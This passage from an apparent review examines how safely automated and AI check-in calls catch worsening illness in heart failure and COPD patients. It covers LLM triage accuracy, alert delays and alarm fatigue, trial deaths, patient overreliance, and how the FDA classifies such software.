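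The same doctor didn't agree that the asthma case was clearly an emergency, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay. If the doctor is right, most of the original 52% disappears. But this is only one doctor's view, and the models underrated the urgency of the symptoms-only asthma case in every format. For a breathless patient like Doreen, it seems safer to assume the models' weakness is real.

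### Newer models

The test closest to Doreen's situation is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots in July 2026. Respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Fifty questions described problems that needed immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% of these as less urgent than they were, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. With only 50 such questions, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

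*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, an October 2026 test of six models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, found 89% accuracy. The models generally recognised the emergencies, and more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a model that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

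*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two LLM systems on 10,030 cases from emergency department records, which are messier than short written cases, and compared their ratings with reference levels on a five-level urgency scale. The better system rated 13.1% of all cases too low, but 67.1% of the most urgent ones. Nearly all of the errors among the most urgent cases were by a single level, and a second-level rating still means that the patient shouldn't wait. The system also rated 26.3% of sudden neurological problems too low, so an overall rate can hide a type of emergency that a system handles badly.

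These tests used different cases and scales, so they don't show how much newer models have improved. None included the strongest models available in late 2026.

### When ordinary people describe the symptoms

In nearly all of these tests, researchers wrote the patient's side and included the relevant facts, but real people leave things out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

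When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the LLMs, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using the same models were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the comparison group. They were also worse than that group at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

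The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants were describing assigned scenarios, so they weren't frightened or short of breath and didn't know how the illness felt. The three models are also old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer ones. People might get more questions from a better model, but its answers would still depend on what they chose to tell it.

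*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, provides some evidence from people with real symptoms. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, though the study with the lowest rate may have counted only errors that could cause harm. In one study, 53% of patients whom the tool rated as emergencies had no emergency department visit in the next 48 hours. Some may not have needed one, but even a correct rating doesn't guarantee that the patient goes.

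### Why check-ins may do better or worse

All of these tests concern people who have noticed a problem and want advice. A scheduled check-in has some advantages because the clinic chooses the questions and can ask every heart failure patient about breathlessness when lying flat, instead of waiting for someone to mention it. The software may also have access to the patient's diagnoses, medicines and previous answers.

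A check-in can also pass the decision to a person. ChatGPT Health had to choose between "now" and "within 48 hours", and the wrong choice could delay treatment by a day or more. In a check-in programme with a nurse on duty, either choice could lead to a phone call within the hour, so some under-triage would do less harm. The conditional advice in the ketoacidosis case would also work better, because the system could wait for the blood sugar reading and respond to it.

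But someone who opens a chatbot is already worried, while someone who answers a scheduled call may want to get off the phone, or may say "fine" out of habit. Overreaction also causes more trouble in check-ins, because most patients are well on any given day. ChatGPT Health overrated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases, usually by recommending a routine appointment. That is a nuisance for one user, but it could overwhelm a clinic that checks on thousands of patients a week.

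None of these studies measured how often a scheduled check-in misses an emergency, so neither 8% nor 52% is a good estimate of that rate.

### From Friday night to Monday morning

Even if the system correctly rates Doreen's answer as urgent and sends an alert, at many programmes nobody will see it until Monday. Neither the 2021 Pennsylvania programme nor Tele-HF had staff reading alerts at weekends. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* (van Steenkiste, Lupgens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch blood pressure programme in which nurses dealt with all of a patient's weekend alerts together on Monday. That delay is usually reasonable for blood pressure, but Doreen would wait about 60 hours with an urgent problem.

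Response times were shorter in an Australian trial of 164 heart patients, *A Smartphone-Based Model of Care to Support Patients With Cardiac Disease*. When an alert led staff to contact a patient, the median response time was 5 hours and the mean was 12.5. If the patient then needed a consultation, the median wait was 26 hours and the mean was 56. The means are well above the medians, so a minority of patients probably waited much longer. The monitored group still had about half as many unplanned readmissions over six months as the comparison group (21 against 41), so a wait of several hours may be acceptable for problems that develop slowly, but not for someone too breathless to lie flat.

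Some alerts get no recorded response. *Cancer Care Team's Management of Clinical Alerts* (Rincones, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2023) reports on monthly symptom questionnaires at four Australian cancer centres, where staff were supposed to phone patients within two or three days of an alert. Records showed action on 383 of 877 alerts (43.7%). The share ranged from 25.5% at one centre to 79.3% at another.

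*Adherence to Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring and Subsequent Clinical Interventions* (Lehmann, de Ligt and colleagues, 2023) reports on 39 people in Austria with myeloma, a blood cancer. There was no documented response from the nurse to 58 of 112 breathlessness alerts (52%), compared with 29% of pain alerts and 19% of fatigue alerts. In both studies, staff may have dealt with some problems without recording it, but without a record a clinic can't check whether anyone helped the patient.

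When staff do ring, they may not get through. In the study by Rincones and colleagues, 111 of 496 recorded actions were failed attempts to reach the patient. A patient who doesn't answer may be asleep, in hospital, or too ill to reach the phone.

### Alarm fatigue

Staff who receive many pointless alerts can start to ignore important ones too, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies of remote monitoring and decision-support software in which clinicians overrode between 37.9% and 59.6% of alerts. Clinicians should dismiss false alerts, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, but they can get used to dismissing alerts and stop looking at them closely.

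Even a small programme can produce many alerts. *Mobile Phone-Based Telemonitoring for Heart Failure Management* describes a trial with 50 monitored patients in which one cardiologist received 1,367 alert emails and a colleague who covered for three weeks received 311. That is about 34 alerts per patient, nearly the same as in Tele-HF. Clinicians phoned patients 480 times over six months and changed medicines or gave instructions about them 105 times.

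A lot of nurses' follow-up work is confirming that nothing is wrong. *Does Telehealth Monitoring Identify Exacerbations of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* classified 360 entries in nurses' notes. In 104 of them, the nurse had checked the readings and found that no action was needed. At the Dutch hospital, 77% of the actions nurses took on alerts were purely administrative, and only 150 of 2,101 actions (7%) changed a patient's treatment.

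Van Steenkiste and colleagues estimated the nurses' workload at 6.2 minutes per patient per month, assuming 5 minutes for an administrative action and 10 for a clinical one. This seems too low, because it spreads a yearly total of about 74 minutes per patient over twelve months, and patients were active for only about seven on average. The figure for an active month would be nearly 11 minutes, close to the workload in the heart failure calling pilot. The Australian heart trial's cost model allowed far more, 5.8 hours per patient per year, or 29 minutes a month. At that rate, one full-time nurse could monitor about 358 people, but only during working hours.

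Clinics can reduce nurses' workload by raising the blood pressure limits that trigger alerts. The Dutch researchers calculated that raising them by 10 mmHg for systolic pressure and 5 for diastolic would remove about half of the alerts and save nurses about 100 hours a year. They assumed that the alerts nurses handled administratively had no effect on patients, but didn't check whether any of them had been an early sign of trouble. Since 25 of the 174 patients triggered more than half of the alerts that nurses had to handle, it might be safer to adjust those patients' limits or check their cuffs, and keep everyone else's limits the same.

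The most sensitive setting doesn't always help the most patients. Suppose 10 patients are in trouble one day, and a clinic's only nurse can handle 50 alerts a day. A sensitive setting flags 9 of the 10, along with 141 people who are fine. If the nurse works through these 150 alerts in random order, about 3 of the 9 will get help that day. A stricter setting flags 7 of the 10 and 43 people who are fine. The nurse can handle all 50 of those alerts, so all 7 get help, but the other 3 get none.

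Sorting alerts by urgency improves on both settings, provided the sorting is accurate. Covidom's control centre handled 285,496 alerts, and the system marked 9.6% of them as high priority. But sorting also makes it more dangerous to underrate an urgent case. If the software gives Doreen's alert ordinary priority, the nurse may not get to her that day.

### Rules for emergencies and live transfers

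One common proposal is a short list of answers, such as chest pain, fainting or being unable to lie flat, that trigger the emergency response whatever the LLM concludes. The list should only be able to raise the urgency. Otherwise, if a patient reported a serious symptom that wasn't on it, the system could cancel a correct warning from the LLM.

The evidence on rules is mixed. Heerschap and colleagues compared their LLM system with a version that added rules, and the version with rules did worse, rating the urgency of 29.8% of cases too low. Despite making more errors, the version with rules was more consistent in a smaller test on 40 cases. It gave the same urgency level on all 20 repeats of each case, while the system without rules gave its most common answer 85% of the time. But the version with rules ran partly on GPT-4o, an older model, so the study doesn't show that the rules caused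 the extra errors.

Rule-based systems also miss problems that their designers didn't foresee. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* tested NHS 111 Online, the British health service's rule-based symptom checker, on five emergencies. The checker sent four to the emergency department but referred the fifth, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye, to a phone call with a nurse. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five to the emergency department. Five cases are too few to rank the systems, and a nurse might well have caught the eye problem.

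Irrelevant details can also prevent a safeguard from appearing. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, even though the danger to him was the same. A clinic should therefore test its emergency rules on symptoms both alone and with extra information.

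Live transfer, as in the blood pressure call that Advocate Health described, would help Doreen most because no message would have to wait in an inbox. Adams and colleagues recommend escalating automatically when a problem is life-threatening or the AI is uncertain.

The second condition is hard to meet using the model's own confidence ratings. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of these ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-rated. Running the same case several times and escalating if the answers differ might work better, but it wouldn't catch an error that the model makes every time.

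A live transfer also needs someone to answer at nine on a Friday night. TIM-HF2 had doctors on duty at all hours, which is expensive. A clinic that can't afford this could transfer urgent calls to an existing out-of-hours service, or have the software tell Doreen to call an ambulance and alert a relative. Either would be much better than promising to call her back on Monday.

### Deadlines, owners and silence

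The four Australian cancer centres used the same software, yet one acted on three times as large a share of its alerts as another. Much seems to depend on how a centre organises the work. If an alert goes to a shared inbox, each staff member can assume someone else has read it. If each alert has a named owner and a deadline, it is obvious when one has not been dealt with, and the software can then pass that alert to the next person.

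*A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* describes a system like this for older people whose homes had movement sensors. When someone's routine changed, the software emailed them and sent a text if they hadn't replied within an hour. If they still didn't reply, it emailed and then texted a relative or friend they had chosen. If that person didn't respond, a community health worker phoned. The same sequence would suit a patient who doesn't pick up, but for Doreen each step would have to take minutes instead of an hour, and someone would have to decide when to send an ambulance.

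Following up every missed check-in would create many more alerts for staff. The Dutch programme avoided this by having software handle 11,769 alerts about late or missing readings, usually after a single missed measurement. Nurses handled only 277, from 73 patients. This is efficient for blood pressure, but it may be too lax for heart failure, where patients often stop reporting as they get worse. A clinic could follow up sooner with patients who have just left hospital or who normally answer every day.

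### Test calls and audits

Before using an AI caller, a clinic can test it on simulated patients, played by actors or by another LLM. In the largest such test that Adams and colleagues cite, licensed clinicians reviewed more than 307,000 simulated interactions. They found that the medical advice was more than 99% accurate and found no instances of potentially severe harm.

These results may not carry over to real calls. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, scores rose and were only weakly related to how well real people had done with the same scenarios. Simulated patients seem too helpful. Tests would be more informative if some of the patients played down their symptoms, paused for breath, answered a different question or had a television on. A system that fails such a test isn't ready, but one that passes still needs supervision when it starts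 calling real people.

Once the system is running, staff tend to review the calls that produced alerts, but missed emergencies are among the calls that didn't. Auditing calls rated safe is the only one of these safeguards that can measure how many emergencies the system misses, but it requires a large random sample. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen calls rated safe and find no missed emergencies, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. In a programme that makes 10,000 calls a month, that could mean up to about 100 missed emergencies a month.

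Starting with the patients who came to harm would be more efficient. A clinic could list everyone who died or went to an emergency department within, say, three days of a call rated safe. Reviewers should then listen to the recordings of those calls instead of relying on the summaries. They should also check missed check-ins and alerts that staff closed without phoning the patient.

Without such audits, harm from automated outreach could easily go unnoticed. If Doreen is rated well in Friday's check-in call but arrives at hospital by ambulance on Sunday, her record will show worsening heart failure, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the call. No study in the review of triage tools in primary care reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI, but those tools mostly advised people who had sought help, and only some of the studies examined individual errors. Ardic (2026), in a short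 review of AI agents in medicine, found relatively little forward-looking research in routine care. It is therefore unknown how often missed escalations in automated check-in programmes have injured people.

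## Does being checked on make patients slower to seek help?

Suppose Doreen's clinic texts her every Tuesday so that she gets care sooner, and her ankles start to swell on a Wednesday. Without the texts, she might ring the clinic on Thursday, but because she expects one on Tuesday, she might wait until then to mention the swelling, which would delay her care by five days.

Check-ins could slow patients down in three ways:

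- They wait for the next check-in instead of calling.
- They take silence, or a routine "thank you", as a sign that all is well. If something is in fact wrong, this is false reassurance.
- They stop watching for their own warning signs because they think the clinic is doing it for them.

All three are forms of overreliance, which means leaving a judgement or action to a system that can't reliably perform it. But a patient could do any one of them without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

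If patients were waiting for check-ins to report symptoms, someone whose symptoms began six days before the next check-in would take longer to reach a nurse than someone whose symptoms began the night before. A cluster of requests around check-ins wouldn't be enough to show that patients were waiting. Most requests in the 2021 Pennsylvania programme came in reply to a scheduled text, but those patients might have saved up their problems for the text or might never have mentioned them otherwise. To find out, researchers would have to check whether texted patients phoned the practice less often than similar patients who got no texts.

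A clinic could test for false reassurance by randomly assigning patients one of two replies to the readings they send: "Thank you" or "Thank you. A nurse will read this on Monday." If patients who got only "Thank you" were slower to call when they became ill, that reply probably gave them false reassurance.

To test the claim that monitored patients stop watching for warning signs, researchers would need to check what those patients notice. For example, a nurse could examine patients' ankles for swelling and ask whether they had noticed any. If monitored patients missed it more often than unmonitored patients with equally swollen ankles, that would support the claim.

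Waiting for a check-in could delay care for patients who would otherwise call promptly, but speed it up for those who put off calling. If symptoms start at a random point in the week, the average wait is three and a half days for a weekly check-in and half a day for a daily one. With a weekly check-in, a patient who used to call after one day but now waits for the text would report symptoms two and a half days later on average, while one who used to wait a week would report them three and a half days sooner.

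### Two trials with more deaths

The most alarming result comes from a Minnesota trial, *A randomized controlled trial of telemonitoring in older adults* (Takahashi, Hanson and colleagues, 2010), which tested whether home monitoring would reduce hospital stays and emergency visits among people aged 60 or over. The participants were Mayo Clinic patients with risk scores in the highest tenth. Half got a device that recorded weight, blood pressure and other readings every day and let them speak to a nurse by video. The other half got usual care.

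*Study raises questions about home health monitoring* (Versel) reports the results, which came out in 2012. Within a year, 14.7% of the monitored patients had died, compared with 3.9% of the others. The trial had 205 patients, so that is about 15 deaths against 4. If 19 deaths fell at random between two equal groups, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be dismissed, because so many trials of monitoring have counted deaths that one of them could show a gap this large by chance.

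The researchers couldn't explain the difference. According to Fox News' *Telemonitoring not as effective in keeping older patients out of hospital*, they suggested that the groups may have differed in ways they hadn't measured, such as help from carers or access to transport. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who wasn't involved, suggested that doctors may have overreacted to small changes and treated problems that would have gone away on their own. In a commentary in ACP's *Telemonitoring was associated with greater mortality and did not reduce hospitalizations* (2012), the physician William Hall blamed the follow-up care, which fell to busy primary care offices with little means or incentive to do more than send patients to hospital.

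The researchers also suggested that patients in usual care may have been more aware of serious symptoms because they had regular phone calls with nurse case managers. This explanation is closer to overreliance, but monitored patients talked to nurses too, and nobody reported testing what either group knew.

False reassurance would fit the deaths, but it doesn't fit the hospital figures very well. If monitored patients had stayed at home because they thought all was well, they should have gone to hospital less often than the others. But 64% of them went to an emergency department or were in hospital during the year, compared with 57% of the others. They might still have gone too late, but the trial didn't measure how long they waited.

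The second trial tested a programme run by people rather than software. *A comprehensive care management program to prevent chronic obstructive pulmonary disease hospitalizations* (Fan and colleagues, 2012) studied patients at 20 American veterans' clinics who had been in hospital with COPD in the past year. Those in the programme had four individual lessons and one group lesson about their illness, and scheduled calls from a case manager. They also got a written plan for flare-ups, with prescriptions for a steroid and an antibiotic. I.M. Matters' *Data monitoring committee ends behavioral COPD trial early* (2012) reports that, under the plan, patients were to start the drugs within 48 hours of the first symptoms.

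The researchers planned to enrol 960 patients but had enrolled 426 when the trial's safety committee stopped the programme. By then, 28 of the 209 patients in the programme had died, compared with 10 of the 217 in usual care (hazard ratio 3.00, confidence interval 1.46 to 6.17). The largest difference was in deaths from COPD, with 10 in the programme and 3 in usual care.

Hospital stays for COPD were about equally common in the two groups over a year (27% with the programme and 24% without it), which gives little support to the idea that patients with drugs at home treated themselves and went to hospital too late. The researchers say, in a passage quoted by The Doctor's Channel, that they couldn't identify why patients in the programme hadn't started treatment sooner. If patients were slow to use the drugs, the plan may have failed to change their behaviour rather than made them complacent.

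An editorial published with the trial pointed out that stopping early can exaggerate a difference, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has widened it. When the editorialist pooled this trial with two others of similar programmes, deaths were no more common with the programmes than without them. The editorialist still thought that real harm was possible and that the researchers had collected too little detail to explain it.

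Other trials make it unlikely that monitoring usually increases the risk of death. *Interactive Remote Patient Monitoring Devices for Managing Chronic Health Conditions*, a meta-analysis, found that monitored patients had a 29% lower risk of death in seven studies that followed them for a year, and no clear difference in four studies that lasted six months. Monitoring could still harm a minority of patients, even if it doesn't raise the average risk. The patients in Minnesota were 80 on average, and many had several illnesses, so a programme that helps a 65-year-old with heart failure might not suit them.

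### More readmissions among older patients

A much newer trial, ACCOMPLISH, tested something closer to an ordinary scripted check-in. According to Critical Care Reviews' *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* (2026), it followed 1,286 people in Pennsylvania, many with long-term illnesses, who had gone home after a serious infection. Four groups got symptom questionnaires twice a week for up to 90 days, and a fifth got usual care, which included a phone call from a nurse or care manager in the first week.

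None of the four programmes gave patients more days at home. Among people aged 65 or over, readmissions were more common with the questionnaires:

| Age | Usual care | Questionnaires and nurse call centre | Questionnaires and enhanced team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 29.7% | 47.9% | 38.6% |
| Under 65 | 44.7% | 36.5% | 35.7% |

The enhanced team included nurse practitioners who could order tests and prescribe. UPMC (2026), the health system that ran the trial, reported that the researchers thought clinicians needed to pay immediate attention to the finding in older patients.

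The most obvious explanation is that the questionnaires made older patients, or the nurses who read their answers, quicker to turn to hospital, which would be the opposite of false reassurance. Nurses responded to more than 94% of alerts, and interviews suggest they often did so by referring the patient to a family doctor or an emergency department. But patients can also end up in hospital because they waited too long, and nobody judged whether each readmission was necessary or avoidable.

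More readmissions aren't always a bad result. Critical Care Reviews cites another trial of remote support after sepsis, with 3,548 patients, in which deaths were lower but readmissions slightly higher. In ACCOMPLISH, deaths were similar with the questionnaires (7.1%) and without them (6.5%). The researchers had planned the comparison by age in advance, which makes a chance result less likely, but another trial would need to confirm the finding by age.

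### How long did patients wait?

The direct measure of delay is the time from the first symptom to care, and these trials provide very little evidence about it. Takahashi and colleagues measured hospital and emergency visits. The main outcome of ACCOMPLISH was days at home, while Tele-HF and BEAT-HF reported readmissions and deaths. PRO-TECT, the cancer trial, measured the time to a patient's first emergency visit, but from when the patient joined the trial, not from when symptoms began. The COPD trial comes closest, because Fan and colleagues had enough information about the timing of treatment to say that it hadn't started sooner.

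The delay is also hard to measure accurately. A patient who gets a daily question about swelling will probably notice and remember the day it began. Someone without check-ins may notice it three days later. If both go to the doctor on the same day, the monitored patient will seem to have waited longer, even though she only dated the swelling more accurately. A good trial would therefore also record how sick patients were when they arrived, using measures that don't depend on recall, such as blood oxygen or the amount of fluid on the lungs.

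### Feeling watched

Interviews can show how patients think about being monitored, though not how often they delay seeking help. For *Perceptions of Home Telemonitoring Use Among Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, Lundell, Modig and colleagues (2020) interviewed 13 people in northern Sweden who measured their breathing and blood oxygen at home and answered questions about symptoms. The researchers were testing whether the readings could detect flare-ups, so they didn't act on them. They told the patients this and asked them to contact their usual clinic if they needed help.

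The patients nevertheless described feeling reassured, safe and "looked after". They weren't certain they would notice themselves getting worse, but expected the system to detect it. This is the best evidence that people can feel watched over when nobody is monitoring them. It isn't conclusive, because some of the quoted remarks are hypothetical. For example, a 76-year-old woman said it "would almost be nice" to have someone there, which suggests she knew that nobody was there.

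Some of these patients also doubted their own sense of their health when the readings disagreed with it. That could be dangerous if a breathless patient sees a normal reading and decides she must be fine. Lundell and colleagues contrast this with an earlier Danish study, in which patients doubted the equipment instead.

Patients in other studies describe the same sense of security. *How and Why Telehealth Interventions Improve Self-Care Among Vulnerable Groups of Patients* reports a theme of "watching over me" in interviews about heart failure. *Remotely Monitored Patients' Experiences of the Interpersonal Patient–Nurse Relationship* found a similar sense of security in many studies, and also found that patients were reluctant to disturb nurses. In *Perceptions and Experiences of Heart Failure Patients and Clinicians*, one patient compared losing the system to losing a "crutch".

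However, patients who feel secure aren't necessarily slow to call. Neither the Swedish study nor a recent Norwegian one describes a patient who delayed calling because of the monitoring. Interviews might well miss such patients, since those who were falsely reassured may never realise it and those who died can't take part.

### People who already wait too long

Many patients delay seeking help even without monitoring. A 58-year-old Swedish woman said, "I've waited almost until I'm really bad." She and others didn't want to trouble the staff. *The process of self-care in patients with heart failure* (Østrem, Strömberg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found people with heart failure also delay because they struggle to tell its symptoms from those of other illnesses or of getting older.

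Monitoring may make it easier for some patients to ask for help. *The Contradictions of Telehealth User Experience in Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease (COPD)*, which combines several interview studies, concludes that monitoring removes the "moral dilemma" of seeking help. A patient who feels a bit worse may worry about wasting a nurse's time, but a low oxygen reading gives her a reason to ring. Depending on the patient, calling because of a reading can look like greater dependence or better self-care.

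Østrem and colleagues interviewed 12 Norwegian patients after nurses had monitored them for six weeks, and interviewed 11 of them again about six months after they left hospital. At first the patients relied heavily on the nurses. One said that sending in the morning's readings felt like "a small doctor's visit". But some learned to interpret the readings themselves. One woman noticed that her heart rate was high and contacted her family doctor before the nurse got in touch. By the second interview she was checking her pulse at her neck every morning and night.

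Ten of the 12 patients were newly diagnosed and would probably have learned a lot about their illness in six months anyway. The interviews had no comparison group, and the trial the patients came from excluded people with cognitive impairment. Still, the interviews are evidence against the idea that monitored patients inevitably stop paying attention. One patient said that the daily list of symptoms kept reminding him what to watch for.

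Monitoring that appears to work can also hide a delay in seeking help. In *Implementing telemonitoring in primary care*, a British nurse praised a COPD patient who no longer phoned about every cough and now called only when "he's got all the symptoms". This spares the clinic some needless calls, but flare-ups don't always produce every symptom, so a patient who waits for all of them could wait too long.

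There is only weak evidence that check-ins make the average patient slower to seek help, and there is reason to think they help people who are reluctant to call. The main concern is patients who called promptly before check-ins began.

### Advice from an AI caller

An AI caller can explain, in a friendly voice, why a symptom is probably nothing to worry about. This could be much more persuasive than a scripted check-in, which can reassure patients only with silence or a stock reply. The AI's reassurance may also be wrong, because AI systems sometimes rate urgent problems too low.

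In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, people using an LLM did worse than the LLM did alone. The experiment can't show how much participants trusted the LLM's advice, since some may have ignored good advice while others followed poor advice. A frightened patient might also cling to good news more than a volunteer imagining an illness would.

Real treatment decisions give a better clue. In the diabetes trial of software that learned from each patient's history, patients rejected about a fifth of its recommended insulin doses, a higher share than they rejected from an ordinary calculator. Those rejections are useful only if patients tended to reject the bad recommendations, and the acceptance rates don't show whether they did. People with type 1 diabetes also have years of practice choosing doses, while someone newly diagnosed with heart failure has little experience for judging an AI caller's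 advice.

Studies of everyday use suggest that the relationship changes over time. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep a four-week diary of their use of LLMs while seeking care. Patients used them to prepare for appointments, understand medical terms, negotiate decisions with their doctors and find comfort. The researchers conclude that this shifted agency and trust between patients and clinicians. They had told participants at the start that the tools were no replacement for medical care, which may have made these patients more cautious than most.

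Dai and colleagues interviewed eight older heart patients, who prioritized how their bodies felt and were cautiously optimistic about AI. The patients were already used to wearable devices, so they had had time to learn when to doubt them.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, argue that an agent which constantly directs or flatters its user may gradually erode the person's autonomy and encourage excessive dependence. They also argue that an agent which always defers to the patient could overburden someone who is tired or unwell. The article doesn't test either effect, but studying patients who receive AI calls for years would be a good way to do so.

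None of these studies isolates the effect of false reassurance during a check-in. Researchers could test this by playing volunteers with heart failure a recorded call in which a patient tells an AI caller about worsening breathlessness. Each volunteer would hear one randomly chosen reply from the AI, either correct advice, false reassurance or a neutral "thank you", and then say what they would do next and how soon. If volunteers said they would wait longer after false reassurance than after the neutral reply, an AI caller that discusses symptoms would carry a risk that a text message doesn't.

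### Clinicians and the patients without alerts

Clinicians can rely too much on a system in the same ways. A nurse may wait for an alert before looking at a patient, treat the lack of one as proof that the patient is well, or lose the habit of checking for herself. But there may be no alert only because the patient didn't answer, or because the script had no question about the problem.

Unflagged patients are rarely getting worse, which encourages this habit. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, of whom 10 are getting worse, a system as accurate as Sentinel would leave about 850 unflagged, and only about one of those would be getting worse. A nurse who skipped all 850 would be right about almost all of them and would get very little feedback about the one she missed.

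Agreement between clinicians and software is hard to interpret because it could reflect either good recommendations or overreliance. In ASSIST-HF, for example, the cardiologist agreed completely with the AI about safety, which fits both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers could show clinicians the same patient records, randomly assigning whether each record carries a "no concern" label, and include some patients who later turned out to be seriously ill. If clinicians missed more of those patients when the label was present, they were relying on it too much.

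The label could do most harm when it contradicts the patient. Suppose Doreen rings to say she is breathless, and the nurse sees a steady weight and no alerts on the screen. Some COPD patients in *Implementing telemonitoring in primary care* found that their readings helped them get prompt care. Good readings might have the opposite effect and make it harder for Doreen to get an appointment, however ill she feels.

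Clinicians can also put too much faith in an alert. Krumholz suggested, in discussing the Minnesota deaths, that doctors may have treated people who would have been better left alone. Telling staff to trust the system less could therefore reduce one error, but telling them to trust it more could increase the other. It would probably help more to require a nurse to ask about symptoms before acting on a reading, and to act on a worrying symptom even if the readings are normal.

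### Telling patients what nobody is watching

The simplest remedy is to tell patients what the system doesn't monitor and when someone will read their replies. The Swedish study suggests that telling them once isn't enough, since its patients knew that nobody would act on their readings and still spoke of feeling looked after. They also said it was easy to forget what they had heard at the start, and some wanted it repeated both aloud and in writing. A clinic could put a warning in every message, such as "Nurses read these replies from Monday to Friday, 9 to 5."

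Patients who are told that nobody reads their answers at the weekend may not bother to answer then. In Los Angeles, patients completed fewer calls after staff stopped following up. It still seems worth telling patients, because weekend answers do little good if nobody reads them.

A second remedy is safety-netting, which means telling patients which changes should make them seek help, how soon, and from whom. "Call us if you get worse" leaves Doreen to decide what counts as worse. A better message would be, "If you can't lie flat because of your breathing, call an ambulance now. Don't wait for our next text." It should also say that one sign is enough reason to seek help, so that patients don't wait until they have every sign on the list.

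Safety-netting is especially useful when the caller is an AI. If every call ends with the same few danger signs, regardless of how the software rates the patient's answers, a patient wrongly rated as being well still hears when to get help. But patients may stop listening to a message they have heard fifty times, so a clinic might do better to ask them occasionally to repeat the signs back. Trials could easily test these ideas by giving different patients different closing messages, but none of those described here did so.

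Trials of teaching patients to recognise symptoms have had disappointing results. In MESSAGE-HF, people who got educational texts reported looking after themselves better, but their main clinical results didn't improve. The COPD programme taught patients about flare-ups and gave them a plan and the drugs to carry it out, but more of them died than patients receiving usual care. TIM-HF2's benefit faded after monitoring stopped, which would also fit with patients having learned little that lasted, although there are other explanations.

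The Norwegian patients seem to have learned more, perhaps because a nurse commented on their readings as they came in. A patient who hears "your pulse is high today, ring your doctor" can connect the advice with how she feels at that moment, which is harder in a lesson. A check-in could teach similarly by explaining why it asks each question, then gradually asking the patient to judge her own answers.

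Trials of education and phone support often have no independent committee to watch for harm while they are running. People noticed the COPD deaths when they did only because the veterans' health system required such a committee. Fan and colleagues recommend considering one for trials of behavioural programmes. Trials of check-ins should also have one, and it should monitor how ill patients are when they first ask for help as well as how many die.

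## Who is responsible, and what do regulators and payers require?

An ordinary clinic has no trial committee watching for harm, so its patients depend on the duties that laws and contracts place on the clinic and its suppliers. Those duties vary with what the software does. It might message Doreen to ask whether she needs help and pass her reply to a nurse, message her after rating how urgent her breathlessness is, or tell her to take an extra diuretic tablet.

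With the request for help, people still make every medical judgement, and the clinic's main duty is to read the reply in time. Software that rates urgency does part of a nurse's job, so its maker also becomes responsible for its accuracy. Advice about medicines can hurt Doreen even if a person reads every message. Hodson quotes Atman Health's chief medical officer as saying that one wrong adjustment in heart failure can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an irregular heartbeat.

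### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A text that only asks whether a patient needs help probably isn't subject to most of the rules. FDA doesn't count appointment reminder software as a device. According to FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the agency also doesn't expect makers to seek its review for low-risk software that automates simple tasks for clinicians or helps patients manage an illness without suggesting specific treatments.

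Software that rates urgency is harder to classify. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption twice in January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, lists four conditions that software must meet to be exempt:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
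2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms or test results.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely on it.

A single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a signal. Daily home readings fall somewhere between the two, which the guidance describes as a continuum. HearO, which analyses the sound of a patient's voice for signs of fluid, would probably fail the first condition.

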